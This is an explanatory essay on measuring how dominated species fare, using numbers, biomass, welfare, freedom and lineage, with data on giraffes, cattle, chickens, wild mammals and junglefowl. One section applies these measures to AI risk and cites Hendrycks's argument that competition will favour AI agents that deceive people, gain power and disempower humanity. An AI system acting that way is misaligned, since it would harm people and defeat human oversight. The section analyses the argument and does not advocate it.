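# Numbers, welfare and freedom as measures of how species fare under a dominant power

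## The question and the five measures

Humans decide much of what happens to other large animals. They breed some in enormous numbers, hunt others until few remain, keep a few as companions, and clear or protect the land the rest live on. A *dominant power* is a species or system whose choices largely determine what happens to another species. A *dominated species* is one whose fate depends more on a dominant power than on its own members. Neither term implies hostility. A farmer who drains a marsh to plant wheat determines what happens to the frogs in it, possibly without ever having thought about them.

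An observer can judge how a dominated species is faring by how many members it has, how much they weigh in total, how well they live, how free they are, or whether their line of descent continues. Species often do well on some of these five measures and badly on others. Chickens, for example, are the most numerous birds on Earth, but most of them live short and painful lives. This conflict has long concerned people who think about farming and conservation. It now also concerns people who worry about artificial intelligence, because a machine more capable than humans might relate to humans roughly as humans relate to other animals.

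### Harari's puzzle

In *Were animals the main victims of history?*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari compares the animals that fill children's books with the animals that people keep. He counts about 80,000 giraffes against 1.5 billion cattle, and 200,000 wolves against 400 million dogs. He writes that the domesticated species are a great success from a narrow evolutionary point of view. Yet he ranks cows and chickens "among the most miserable creatures that ever lived", and regards this gap between evolutionary success and individual suffering as one of the most important lessons of history.

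The evolutionary standard he has in mind "measures success by the number of DNA copies", in a line from his book *Sapiens* that appears in Stone Pier Press' *How animals lost out to humans*. A cow's pain affects that number only if it causes her to leave fewer calves. In the wild it often would, since a starving or injured animal seldom breeds well. On a farm the owner supplies the food and chooses which animals breed, so a breed that grows fast or gives a lot of milk will spread whether or not its members are in pain.

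In *Sapiens*, Harari compares a wild rhinoceros from a species close to extinction with a calf that spends its short life in a tiny box before slaughter. He thinks the rhinoceros is probably the more contented of the two, and that being one of the few left does not make it less contented. By the same reasoning, the calf gets no comfort from belonging to a species of more than a billion.

It is hard to dispute that a species' numbers are not a benefit its members experience. But numbers can still matter. Someone may want rhinoceroses to go on existing for reasons unconnected with how any rhinoceros feels. Rarity can also hurt individuals, for instance when the last few animals cannot find mates or can breed only with close kin. Harari's example does not show these harms, partly because he chose to describe a contented rhinoceros.

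His giraffe figure is out of date. The Giraffe Conservation Foundation's *How many giraffe are there and are they ‘Endangered’?* gives about 140,000 for the whole of Africa. If there are still 1.5 billion cattle, the ratio has fallen from nearly 19,000 cattle per giraffe to about 11,000, which does not change his argument. The comparison is also inexact, because giraffes are not the wild relatives of cattle in the way that wolves are of dogs. The wild relative of cattle was the aurochs, an ox that died out in the seventeenth century, so a like-for-like comparison would be between 1.5 billion cattle and no aurochs.

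Harari applies the same puzzle to people. In his account, the first farmers took on long, hard work in the fields while their numbers grew. LitCharts' *Yuval Noah Harari* quotes him asking why any sane person would accept a lower standard of living just "to multiply the number of copies of the Homo sapiens genome". He answers that nobody agreed to it, and he calls the Agricultural Revolution a trap.

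### Five measures

- Count is the number of individuals. It can mean the stock, which is the number alive at one moment, or the flow, which is the number born or killed per year. For animals that farmers slaughter young, the yearly flow can be several times the stock.
- Biomass is the total mass of all living members of a group. One elephant weighs about as much as 200,000 mice, so biomass follows the food and land a group uses more closely than the number of lives in it. Count and biomass are two ways of measuring abundance, or how much of a species there is.
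- Individual welfare is how well or badly a life goes for the one who lives it. To apply it, an observer needs a view about what makes an animal's life good and some evidence of what the animal feels.
- Freedom, for an animal, usually means autonomy: acting on its own motives without another's control. A stricter version, non-domination, requires that nobody hold unchecked power to interfere with it, even a power that the holder never uses.
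- Lineage is a line of descent from ancestors to descendants, and it ends at extinction. In its simplest form the measure has only two values, surviving or extinct, and a small breeding herd in a zoo is enough for "surviving".

Count, biomass and lineage describe a group, while welfare and freedom belong to individuals. To judge a whole species by welfare or freedom, one has to add up or average across its members, and philosophers disagree about how to do that.

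### Whose good, which baseline, what period

Two people can agree on the measure and still disagree about how a species is doing, because the question leaves three further things open.

How well a species is faring depends partly on whose good is being measured. Harari's narrow evolutionary standard is about genes, so it would rate a farm animal highly even if every individual suffered. A conservationist usually cares about the group, and may accept the death of some animals to keep a population healthy. An animal-welfare advocate cares about each member. The answer also depends on how the group is defined. Zoologists long treated giraffes as one species, but the Giraffe Conservation Foundation recognizes four, and their situations differ greatly. The foundation's *State of Giraffe 2025* (2025) estimates that there are 68,837 southern giraffes and only 7,037 northern ones. A single total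 for all giraffes would obscure this difference, because northern giraffes make up only a twentieth of it.

How a species seems to have fared also depends on the baseline, the state with which one compares its present condition. For giraffes, the Giraffe Conservation Foundation reports estimates of more than a million in the eighteenth century, 155,000 in the 1980s and fewer than 100,000 in 2016. Today's 140,000 is at least 86 percent below the first figure, about a tenth below the second and more than 40 percent above the third. The Foundation attributes the rise since 2016 to better data as well as successful conservation, so part of it is not a change in the number of giraffes. The early loss is also linked to Harari's pairing, because in the late 1800s rinderpest, a disease that infected cattle brought from Europe, killed giraffes in great numbers.

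The baseline for farm animals can be the past, their wild relatives, or what would have happened if humans had never kept them. The last comparison is awkward for most farmed calves, because they would not have existed without farming, and it is unclear whether a calf can be better or worse off than if it had never lived.

The period matters separately from the baseline. Harari writes that the practices behind domestication grew crueler over the centuries, so a judgment about the welfare of cattle depends on the century considered. A species' prospects can also differ from its present condition. The rhinoceros may be content today while its species has a few decades left. The calf's species looks secure, but its numbers would fall if people lost their appetite for beef and milk.

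### Gorillas, chickens and AI

Writers on AI draw mainly two comparisons from the animal record. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the gorilla comparison famous in *Superintelligence*, his 2014 book about machines that surpass humans in general intelligence. He argues that humans owe their dominant position to certain capabilities of the human brain that gorillas lack, and that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. If machines surpassed human brains in the same way, humanity's fate would depend on the machines. Bostrom adds that humans have an advantage because they build the machines and may be able to shape what the machines do, whereas gorillas had no hand in designing people.

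As stated, the argument is about dependence. It doesn't specify what the machines would do, just as human power alone doesn't determine whether people shoot gorillas or protect them. When Bostrom uses the comparison in conversation, however, he includes an outcome. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* reports that he sometimes points to two primates, one dominating the planet and the other "at the edge of annihilation". The harm in that example is that the second primate is rare and could go extinct.

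Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose work on neural networks underlies today's AI, uses a different animal, the chicken. After he left Google in 2023, he told Time (2023) that AI would become smarter than people and take over, and "if you want to know what that feels like, ask a chicken". He repeated the line in a June 2025 podcast interview, transcribed in The Singju Post's *Godfather of AI* (2025). He has not softened his view since, and in October 2026 he joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*.

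The chicken and the gorilla illustrate different harms. Gorillas are few, and those in the wild still live much as gorillas always have, on land that humans could take from them. Few animals are further from extinction than chickens, but their lives are bad. The *Time* article mentions Hinton's remark just after his worry that AI could wipe out humanity, which makes the chicken an odd choice. A guarantee that humans would survive in large numbers would address much of the fear raised by the gorilla comparison, but almost none of the fear raised by the chicken comparison.

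Other writers consider a third kind of loss. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in an account by The Next Web, asks whether humans can keep their "supremacy and autonomy" alongside much more intelligent machines. Humans could lose these and still be numerous and comfortable. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition between companies and between militaries will favor AI agents that take over human roles, deceive people and gain power, and that humanity could therefore lose control of its future. A lasting loss of control is called disempowerment, whether or not anyone dies. Hendrycks also describes humans as "one of the most successful species on the planet" without saying by what measure. The measure cannot be a count of individuals, since chickens outnumber people. But the AI agents he expects to succeed are those best at surviving and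 spreading, which is much closer to counting copies.

Hinton's own examples also shift between the measures. In The Singju Post's transcript, his interviewer, Steven Bartlett, responds to the chicken example by talking about his French bulldog, who has no idea where his owner goes or what he does all day. Hinton agrees that the gap in intelligence will be like that. But a pet dog may live very well while having no say over where it lives, when it eats or whether it breeds. Later Hinton sketches the outcome he would count as good, in which a dim chief executive makes suggestions, a brilliant assistant makes everything work, and the executive feels great without understanding that he is not really in control. The executive fares well by welfare but poorly by non-domination, because the assistant could decide at any point that she does not need him. The only case Hinton can name of a less intelligent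 party controlling a more intelligent one is a baby and its mother, who cannot bear to hear it cry, and he concedes that this does not work with every mother.

### Reference classes and base rates

A speaker may pick the gorilla or the chicken to make a point, but one case cannot show how often such things happen. To estimate that, forecasters use a reference class, a set of past cases they take as similar to a new one, and a base rate, how often some outcome occurred among those cases. Suppose an insurer knows only that a new customer is nineteen. If 8 in 100 of last year's nineteen-year-old drivers had an accident, 8 percent is a sensible first estimate of his risk, which the insurer can adjust on learning more. The estimate depends on the class chosen, and the rate for drivers of all ages would probably be lower.

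To apply the method to dominated species, one would list the species that have come under human power and count how many fared badly. This requires first choosing a measure. Chickens have fared well by count, biomass or lineage but badly by welfare, so a base rate for AI catastrophe drawn from such a list will depend on the measure used.

Past cases may also be too different from AI to be a good guide. Hinton says in the 2025 interview that people have never had to deal with anything smarter than themselves, and that nobody knows how to estimate the probabilities. He often gives a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will wipe out humanity, and describes the figure as "just gut". If he is right that nothing in the past resembles the situation, the animal record is weak evidence about it, and so is the comparison with chickens.

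## Counting animals and weighing them

Most comparisons between farm animals and wild ones begin with abundance, because it is the easiest of the five measures to express as a number. Abundance can be measured as a count or as biomass, which is the number of animals in a group times their average weight. Average weights are fairly easy to find, but most wild species have never been counted well.

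### From local surveys to global totals

The total weight of people is the easiest to estimate. Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world’s mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025) explains that one widely used estimate multiplies the 2021 population of 7.95 billion by an average weight of 50 kilograms across adults and children to get 398 million tonnes. Livestock is nearly as simple because governments report head counts to the Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations, and researchers multiply each count by a standard weight for the region. Dogs are harder because many are strays. Researchers assume just under a billion of them at 22 kilograms each, or about 20 million tonnes, which Our World in Data considers plausible but on the high side.

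The main source for wild mammals is *The global biomass of wild mammals* (Greenspoon, Krieger and colleagues, 2023), a census by a group at the Weizmann Institute of Science in Israel. The group estimates that marine mammals weigh about 40 million tonnes in total, with a range of 20 to 80 million. It found population reports for only 392 species, nearly all from the Red List, the extinction-risk assessments of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN). Those species are about 6 percent of the total but more than half of the estimated weight, since people tend to count large animals first.

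For the other species, the group built a statistical model that relates population density (animals per square kilometer) to traits such as body mass, diet, range size and threat category. The researchers used it to predict a density for each uncounted species, then multiplied that density by the area where the species probably lives. To convert numbers into weight, they assumed that 60 percent of any population are adults and that an adult weighs twice as much as a juvenile, so the average animal weighs 80 percent as much as an adult.

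Each step adds error. Clark (2023), in *The most abundant mammals on Earth*, a commentary on the census, expects the errors to be "massive" and to differ between species. Surveyors can count elephants from a plane in the dry season, but white-tailed deer hide well, and camera traps record their activity, not their number. The IUCN warns against treating its population figures as concrete estimates. Some inputs are also old or incomplete. According to Our World in Data's *Just ten species make up almost half the weight of all wild mammals on Earth* (2025), the kangaroo counts date from 2011 and cover only the areas where Australia allows commercial hunting.

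Estimates for wild birds are even less certain. Researchers have multiplied roughly 300 billion birds by 80 grams each to get 24 million tonnes, and have also extrapolated from about 900 well-studied species to get 5 million. The usual figure of 11 million tonnes is the geometric mean of these two estimates. *Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined* (Rosenberg, Wiedenhofer and colleagues, 2025) uses only about 3 million. Poultry weigh some 30 million tonnes, so farmed birds outweigh wild ones on any of these figures, but the ratio could be anywhere from almost even to ten to one.

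### Mammals since 1850

In *The global biomass of mammals since 1850*, Greenspoon and colleagues (2025) extend the Weizmann group's mammal estimates back in time. They estimate that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly as much as people and their domesticated mammals together. People and domesticated mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes, while the wild total has fallen by more than half. The Weizmann Institute of Science's *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025) puts today's wild total at 60 million tonnes, a fall of 70 percent. The estimates below are rounded and do not add up exactly.

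| Group | 1850s (million tonnes) | Now (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Wild marine mammals | 130 | 40 |
| Wild land mammals | 50 | 20 |
| People and domesticated mammals | 200 | 1,100 |

Most of the loss was at sea, where industrial whalers killed great whales in huge numbers, mainly in the middle of the twentieth century. Countries banned commercial hunting of the great whales about forty years ago, but the populations have only partly recovered. Marine mammals as a whole have lost about 70 percent of their biomass since the 1850s, or 90 million tonnes. Over the same period about 2 percent of marine mammal species went extinct, roughly three out of 140, so a list of extinctions alone does not show how much biomass was lost.

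Greenspoon and colleagues acknowledge that the historical figures for wild mammals rest on limited data. The figure for people and livestock in the 1850s is much more reliable, because governments were already counting both.

Using 1850 as a baseline also understates the human effect on land, since people had by then been hunting large mammals for tens of thousands of years. Our World in Data puts land mammals at 120 million tonnes 100,000 years ago. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* (Manzano, Pardo and colleagues, 2023) argues that such estimates are far too low. It assumes 10 tonnes of wild herbivores per square kilometer on 62 million square kilometers of open grazing country and 1 tonne per square kilometer on another 71 million of poorer land, for a total of about 700 million tonnes. Today's 20 million tonnes of wild land mammals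 is 60 percent below the 1850s figure, more than 80 percent below the 120 million, and about 97 percent below the 700 million.

### The dispute over the wild total

The ecologist Luca Santini and two colleagues objected to the 2023 census, arguing that Red List reports are the wrong data for estimating biomass and that the Weizmann group had understated its uncertainty. They proposed multiplying each species' local population density, as measured by field researchers, by the size of its range. When the Weizmann group repeated this calculation, it got 55 million tonnes for just 158 species, more than twice its own figure for all wild land mammals.

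Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Reply to Santini et al*, answered that the alternative gives absurd results for animals that people know well. It implies that eastern gray kangaroos outnumber Australians 20 to 1, which would mean more than 500 million kangaroos against the 22 million in the group's own data. For the blue wildebeest, it gives ten times the number that experts accept. The likely reason is that researchers study animals where there are plenty of them, so a density from a good site is a poor guide to the whole range. Some of the measurements also date from the 1970s, before many populations declined. (The estimate of 700 million tonnes by Manzano and colleagues is open to the same objection, since many of its densities come from African reserves where grazing animals do well.)

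Santini's group also reported that it could not reproduce the figures for seven of the ten heaviest marine mammals. The Weizmann group found a few small mistakes in them, and correcting these changed the marine total by less than 1 percent.

The argument about uncertainty is harder to settle. For each species with a population report, the Weizmann group allowed for an error of a factor of two either way, which was wider than the published ranges it had found for the heaviest species. It added that summing over many species reduces the relative error. That is true when the errors are in different directions, but a bias shared by most Red List assessments would remain in the total. Clark thinks the unmeasured errors are unlikely to cancel out.

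So the reply shows that Santini's method fails for several of the largest species, but not that the Red List numbers are right. Which estimate is right makes little difference to a comparison between people and wildlife. If the 158 species did weigh 55 million tonnes, wild mammals would rise from about 5 percent of all mammal biomass to about 8 percent, or a little more after adding the remaining species. People and their animals would still outweigh them by about ten to one. The dispute matters more for the 70 percent decline, because that figure depends on the errors at both ends of the period.

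### Chickens alive and chickens killed

Farm animals are much easier to count, but there are two very different counts of chickens. *The broiler chicken as a signal of a human reconfigured biosphere* (Bennett, Thomas and colleagues, 2018) gives both from FAO data for 2016, when 22.7 billion chickens were alive at one time and people ate 65.8 billion over the year. Both numbers have since grown. A veterinary review, *Utilizing Flaxseed as an Antimicrobial Alternative in Chickens*, gives about 27 billion poultry alive, most of them chickens.

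In 2024, the latest year in the FAO's slaughter data, people killed 87.9 billion land animals for food, according to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026). About 5.5 billion were ducks, geese and turkeys. The 4.2 billion ducks alone outnumbered cows, pigs and sheep combined. That leaves close to 80 billion chickens, slightly more than the 75 billion a year that the news site Sentient Media reports.

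When numbers are steady, a simple formula connects the stock of living birds with the yearly flow to slaughter:

stock = flow × lifespan

Suppose a farm takes in 1,000 chicks every week and sends each batch to slaughter at six weeks. It always holds six batches, or 6,000 birds, and kills 52,000 a year. Multiplying the number killed each year by the lifespan in years gives the same result, since 52,000 times 6/52 is 6,000. Broilers, chickens raised for meat, typically live about six weeks, so the number killed each year is nearly nine times the number alive at any moment. Chan, Franks and Hayek (2022), in *The ‘sustainability gap’ of US broiler chicken production*, applied this formula to the United States, where broilers live 47 days on average. At 9.25 billion birds a year, about 1.2 billion are alive at any moment.

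The world figures do not fit together so well. If all of the roughly 80 billion chickens killed each year were six-week broilers, about 9 billion would be alive at a time, a third of the reported stock. Laying hens explain part of the gap, since they live for a year or more. The world produced about 94 million tonnes of hen eggs in 2024, according to FAO's *Agricultural production statistics 2010–2024* (2025). At 60 grams an egg and 250 eggs a hen each year, that takes about 6 billion hens. The remaining 11 billion or so birds must include breeding birds, young hens not yet laying, and slow-growing village chickens.

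Faulty statistics may explain the rest. Bennett and colleagues noticed the same mismatch in the 2016 data and suspected that the slaughter figure was too low, but the stock figure could equally be too high. *Sales of antimicrobials for veterinary use, Bangladesh, 2023* lists 320 million live broilers and 324 million slaughtered that year. If broilers live six weeks, slaughtering 324 million a year implies that only about 37 million are alive at any time. Our World in Data's *Number of poultry birds* (2026) explains that the FAO defines stocks as the animals present on the day of the survey. A country that reported a year's production instead would inflate its stock almost ninefold.

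Harari's figure of 50 billion chickens makes sense only as the number slaughtered in a year, though it is out of date. It is about twice the FAO's number for chickens alive at one time. His figure of 1.5 billion cattle, however, counts animals alive at one time, so comparing the two makes chickens look about twice as numerous relative to cattle as they are.

The choice between stock and flow depends on the purpose. The stock is the number of birds living in farm conditions at a given moment, and the flow is the number raised and slaughtered each year. Chan and colleagues calculated how both would change if American farms switched to slower-growing breeds with fewer leg problems. The slowest-growing breed they considered would be slaughtered at 69 days instead of 47 and would still weigh less than today's broiler. To produce the same amount of meat, farms would have to kill 27 percent more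 birds a year. Because each bird would also live 47 percent longer, the stock would rise by 87 percent. A reform meant to help chickens would therefore increase both numbers, and whether that is good for them depends on how well the additional birds live.

The official count of deaths also omits the male chicks that hatcheries kill because they will never lay eggs (Our World in Data, 2024). There is no official count for fish, because the FAO records them by weight.

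### Where count and weight disagree

Chickens outnumber cattle about 18 to 1, but cattle outweigh all poultry by more than 12 to 1. The same reversal appears among wild mammals. Bats make up two-thirds of them by number but only about a tenth by weight, according to the Weizmann Institute of Science. Figures for five large species, from Our World in Data, show how weakly a species' population and total weight are related.

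| Species | Individuals (millions) | Total weight (million tonnes) | Average weight (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-tailed deer | 45 | 2.7 | 60 |
| European roe deer | 22.5 | 0.4 | 18 |
| Eastern gray kangaroo | 22 | 0.6 | 27 |
| Moose | 1.35 | 0.5 | 370 |
| African savanna elephant | 0.44 | 1.3 | 3,000 |

There are about a hundred white-tailed deer for every savanna elephant, but all the deer together weigh only twice as much as all the elephants. Total weight is the better guide to how much each species eats. But if each animal has a life that matters to it, there are a hundred times as many such lives among the deer, and a deer's smaller body is no reason to count its life for less.

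Biomass can also change while the number of animals stays the same. Bennett and colleagues report that modern broilers weigh four to five times as much as those from a 1957 breed, so a farmer who replaced the old breed with the same number of modern birds would increase biomass by the same factor. The extra weight has been bad for the birds. Their leg and breast muscles outgrow their hearts and lungs, and many go lame. In one experiment that Bennett and colleagues cite, keeping broilers until nine weeks instead of five raised their death rate sevenfold.

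Both measures depend on which animals are included. People and their livestock make up most of the weight of mammals, but Rosenberg and colleagues note that wild land animals, including insects and other invertebrates, outweigh people about ten to one. The combined biomass of wild and farmed land mammals has roughly quadrupled since 1850, so by total weight alone, land mammals have done extremely well under human rule.

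Neither number measures how the animals live. A hen in a cage and a hen in a garden count the same. The totals also hide a lack of variety. Ten species make up about 40 percent of the biomass of wild land mammals, and the total could stay the same if deer increased and everything else declined. The totals don't show how secure the animals are either. Three companies supply 90 percent of the world's broiler chicks, and commercial chickens have lost at least half of their ancestors' genetic diversity. Modern broilers cannot survive without people, so most of them would disappear within weeks if the industry stopped breeding them.

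### What abundance is good for

The best argument for measuring abundance is that it shows a decline while there is still time to act. A species can lose nearly all its members before it goes extinct, and it may stop filling its ecological role long before then. The Weizmann Institute estimates that in 1850 African elephants alone weighed about as much as all wild land mammals do today, or around 20 million tonnes. All the elephants of Africa and Asia now weigh less than 2 million tonnes. This loss of more than 90 percent doesn't appear in any tally of extinct species. The Weizmann researchers' 2025 paper says extinction "only partially reflects the global status of wildlife," as quoted in Nautilus' *Humans Have Upended the World's Balance of Mammals* (2025).

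Measuring abundance also requires no theory of animal minds. Two people who disagree about whether a fish feels pain can still agree on how many tonnes of fish a fleet landed. They can settle a dispute about elephant numbers by flying another survey, but they may have no agreed way to determine whether the elephants are content.

Counts give early warning only if researchers make them the same way each time. Between its 2023 and 2025 papers, the Weizmann group lowered its estimate of the world's wild boar from 30 million to 20 million. The change came from revised data, but a reader who didn't check the methods would conclude that the population had fallen by a third in two years. For farm animals, even good counts give little useful warning. The number of chickens follows the demand for meat and eggs, so it can rise every year while their lives get worse.

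## Survival of the lineage

A lineage can survive the loss of most of a species' members, and it can continue through animals that look and live very differently from their ancestors. Judging a species by its lineage may therefore mean asking whether the species still exists, how much distinct evolutionary history survives with it, or how many copies of its genes its members have passed on. Cattle have done extremely well by the last measure, although the wild ox they descend from is extinct.

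### Whether the species still exists

Most people who worry about wildlife are concerned with whether species survive. Cardillo (2023), in *Phylogenetic diversity in conservation*, writes that people mourn the loss of a species far more than the decline that precedes it, even if the species had long since stopped playing any part in its ecosystem. Survival is a coarse measure because it doesn't reflect that decline. Marine mammals still do well by this measure because they have lost few species, even though they have lost most of their biomass.

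The survival of a lineage is also hard to observe, because it is difficult to prove that the last animal has died. Gumbs, Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Global conservation status of the jawed vertebrate Tree of Life*, ranked 70,426 species by how much evolutionary history saving them would preserve. Of the top 704, 52 are classed as "Possibly Extinct".

Whether a species counts as having survived can depend on taxonomy. If northern giraffes died out, zoologists who recognize four species of giraffe would record an extinction, while those who recognize only one would record a regional loss.

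### How much evolutionary history survives

A list of extinctions gives every species equal weight. Faith (1992), in *Conservation evaluation and phylogenetic diversity*, proposed a measure that gives more weight to species with few close relatives. This measure, phylogenetic diversity, is the total length of the branches that connect a set of species on the evolutionary tree, counted back to the root. Biologists measure branch length in evolutionary changes or in years.

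Suppose three species descend from an ancestor that lived 10 million years ago. Species C has been on its own branch ever since. Species A and B shared a branch for 8 million years and split 2 million years ago, so each has a 2-million-year branch of its own.

| Surviving species | Branches counted (million years) | Phylogenetic diversity |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 8 + 2 + 2 + 10 | 22 |
| B and C | 8 + 2 + 10 | 20 |
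| A and B | 8 + 2 + 2 | 12 |
| C | 10 | 10 |

Losing A removes only 2 million years of evolutionary history, because the 8 million that A and B shared remain in B's lineage, whereas losing C removes 10 million. But once A is extinct, losing B also removes 10 million, because no other species remains on that side of the tree. How much a species contributes therefore depends on which of its relatives are still alive.

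Biologists have disagreed about whether to include the root. If it is left out, only the two short tips that join A to B would count after the loss of C, for a total of 4 million years. Faith (2007), in *The Role of the Phylogenetic Diversity Measure, PD, in Bio-informatics*, replied to critics that his 1992 examples had counted back to the root. He includes it because branch length is meant to represent features, such as a type of limb or a chemical defense. Features that evolved along the shared 8-million-year branch are still present in A and B after C dies out, so that branch should still count. *Assessing the utility of conserving evolutionary history* describes Faith's version as the most common.

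The tuatara, a reptile from New Zealand, is a real case much like species C. It is the last member of an order that represents more than 250 million years of evolution. *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated* compares it with a snake in the genus *Thamnophis*, which is about 10 million years old and has 36 species. Losing the tuatara would do far more damage to the evolutionary tree than losing one of those snake species.

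Gumbs and colleagues added up the branch lengths for nearly all jawed vertebrates and got 782 billion years. They then converted each species' Red List category into a probability of extinction, which gave an expected loss of 102 billion years, or 13 percent. Other conversions, for periods of 50 to 500 years, give losses of 11 to 19 percent. Mammals and birds get most of the public's attention, but their expected losses are 10 and 7 percent, compared with 26 percent for turtles and tortoises.

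Cardillo finds mixed evidence that branch length tracks features. In South Africa's Cape region, phylogenetic diversity was a better predictor than species count of where useful plants grow. In the Pyrenees, its link with the variety of plant traits largely disappeared once researchers controlled for the number of species. The evolutionary trees used to calculate phylogenetic diversity are also estimates. In one set of simulations, values calculated from inferred trees were wrong by 6 to 14 percent on average, and by up to 38 percent in the worst cases. Errors of that size could change which of two similar nature reserves ranks higher, but they would hardly affect a comparison between the tuatara and one snake among 36.

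Phylogenetic diversity has a larger gap as a measure of how species fare under a dominant power, because it ignores population size. The world's chickens add the same branch to the tree as one small flock would, and a power that reduced every vertebrate species to a breeding herd in a zoo would preserve all 782 billion years of phylogenetic diversity.

### Domestication as a bargain

A larger population carries more copies of its genes, and by that standard farm animals do far better than their wild relatives. In *The Covenant of the Wild* (1992), the journalist Stephen Budiansky concluded from this that domestication was a bargain that served both sides. He argued that wild animals started the association themselves by scavenging near people, and that the ones that dropped their defenses gained food and protection. According to *Why Animals Came in from the Cold*, a review of the book in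 First Things, he held that even cattle raised for slaughter get something in return, the survival of their kind.

Biologists call the reasoning behind this the gene's-eye view, in which a gene succeeds if it leaves more copies than its rivals. If a gene variant made wild oxen slightly less afraid of people, its carriers might graze near villages, where there are fewer wolves, and raise 10 percent more calves than other oxen. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers would then grow by a factor of 1.1 each generation. After 50 generations it would be 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, times its starting value. Nobody has to intend this, and Larson (2014) presents a model in which people domesticated animals without deliberate selection. So the opening of Budiansky's story is plausible, though there are many rival accounts of how domestication began.

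The spread of a gene doesn't show that anything benefited. As with Harari's farm animals, the genes spread whether or not the oxen are in pain, as long as the 10 percent advantage holds. A large number of descendants is therefore evidence about what spread, but showing that the animals benefited requires separate evidence about their lives. The gene can't have benefited either, since it feels nothing and is no worse off for being rare.

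Budiansky doubts that humans gained from domestication, although their numbers also grew after it. By the same reasoning, the growth in cattle numbers can't prove that cattle gained.

He also argues that domesticated animals escape predators, hunger and parasites. This is a claim about welfare, and it could be true of some animals and false of others. He accepts this when he says that humans break the contract if their animals have worse shelter or protection than they would have had in the wild. The philosopher J. Baird Callicott, who has also suggested that domestication resembles a social contract, thinks that mechanized, impersonal farming can break it. On either account, people could break the contract while the number of animals was still rising.

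Palmer (1997), in *The Idea of the Domesticated Animal Contract*, objects to calling domestication a contract. She doubts that a species can be better or worse off, and asks whether humanity would be in a better state if invaders from space bred people in huge numbers for their fat, their docility and the size of their babies, which would count as an improvement if measured by gene copies.

Animals can't understand an agreement, so a defender of the idea that domestication is a contract has to say either that they consented tacitly, by accepting the benefits, or that they would have consented if they could. Palmer's main objection is that neither kind of consent means anything without an alternative. In Thomas Hobbes's version of the social contract, people submit to a ruler in return for protection and may resist if the ruler threatens their lives. Most domesticated animals have no such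 way out, because breeding has changed them so much that they can't live in the wild. Even if some ancestor chose to live near people, its descendants no longer have that choice. Palmer objects to talk of a contract because it makes human power over animals look like something the animals agreed to, but she does not conclude that domestication is wrong.

### The aurochs and its descendants

Cattle are the best case for the bargain. Their wild ancestor, the aurochs, once lived across much of Eurasia and North Africa. *The Genomic Landscape of Cattle* traces both main types of cattle, the humpless taurine and the humped zebu, to the aurochs, and reports that the last recorded aurochs died in Poland in 1627. Harari puts the current number of cattle at 1.5 billion.

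Zoologists agree on every fact about cattle and the aurochs, but whether they count the species *Bos primigenius* as surviving depends on how they classify cattle. Those who give cattle a species of their own, *Bos taurus*, have to list *Bos primigenius*, the aurochs, as extinct. Those who class cattle as a domestic form of *Bos primigenius* can say that the species has never been more numerous.

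The extinction of the aurochs in Poland in 1627 barely reduced phylogenetic diversity, because the aurochs' lineage continues in cattle. People domesticated the aurochs only about 10,000 years ago, so the part of its branch that ended was about that long, or somewhat longer if the Polish animals had separated from the ancestors of cattle before then. In the worked example above, the extinction of species A removed 2 million years of branch length, about 200 times as much.

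The aurochs lineage seems very successful when measured by gene copies, but some populations contributed far more of those copies than others. European cattle descend mainly from animals that farmers domesticated in the Fertile Crescent and later brought west. *The first aurochs genome reveals the breeding history*, a commentary, describes a survey of mitochondrial DNA, which passes only from mother to offspring. All four British aurochs in the survey had a type called P, which is virtually absent from modern European breeds. The British animals could still have left descendants, because a calf of a wild bull and a farmer's cow would inherit only the cow's mitochondrial DNA. *The genomic legacy of aurochs hybridisation in ancient and modern Iberian cattle* describes wild and domestic herds in Europe exchanging genes in both directions, though the wild European herds contributed much less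 to today's cattle than the herds of the Fertile Crescent did.

Some aurochs populations came under human control, and their descendants multiplied. Others stayed wild, and people hunted them and turned their land into fields and pasture until none were left. So the aurochs did not accept a bargain and prosper as a single group. Budiansky counts the decline of wild species as evidence that domestication was the better choice. It was better for lasting descent, but people caused much of that decline. Where domestication mainly protected animals from people, it looks more like extortion than a bargain.

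### Chicken genes in wild junglefowl

The chicken's main wild ancestor, the red junglefowl, still lives in the forests of South and Southeast Asia. It faces a different threat because it breeds readily with chickens.

Wu, Forcina and colleagues (2023), in *Historic samples reveal loss of wild genotype through domestic chicken introgression*, measured how much domestic chickens have interbred with wild junglefowl. They took DNA from the dried toe pads of museum specimens collected between 1874 and 1939, and used it as a baseline for wild junglefowl before most of the interbreeding. They compared this DNA with that of chickens and of 15 modern junglefowl from the subspecies that chickens probably descend from. The modern junglefowl had roughly 20 to 50 percent domestic ancestry.

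The direction of the change is clearer than its size. A second method gave between 5 and 97 percent for individual birds in Singapore, and between 83 and 96 percent for birds from northern Thailand, northeast India and southwest China. When the researchers used only commercial breeds to represent chickens, the estimates fell to between 30 and 70 percent. Fifteen birds is also a small sample for a species with such a wide range.

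Wu and colleagues report a tenfold fall in the genetic diversity of junglefowl since the museum birds lived, and attribute it to genes from inbred domestic chickens. Interbreeding can't be the whole explanation. A freely mixed population should be at least as diverse as the average of its two sources, but the modern junglefowl were slightly less diverse than the chickens. Inbreeding in small forest populations may account for some of the fall, as may damage to the old DNA that the researchers' corrections missed.

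The mixing also affects genes that distinguish chickens from junglefowl. The team identified eight genes that show signs of selection in chickens and could trace the origin of six of them in modern junglefowl. For five of the six, most of the wild birds carried the domestic version. One of the five helps regulate appetite and body weight.

A list of extinctions would not record any of this, because there would be no last bird and no date like 1627. Junglefowl could remain in the same forests, perhaps in the same numbers, while chicken genes gradually replaced wild ones. Wu and colleagues allow that some of the new genes may help the birds survive. *Historic and modern genomes unveil a domestic introgression gradient* found a continuum from wild to feral birds in Singapore and offers conservation managers a way to identify the wildest birds by appearance, though any cutoff on that continuum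 is partly a matter of choice.

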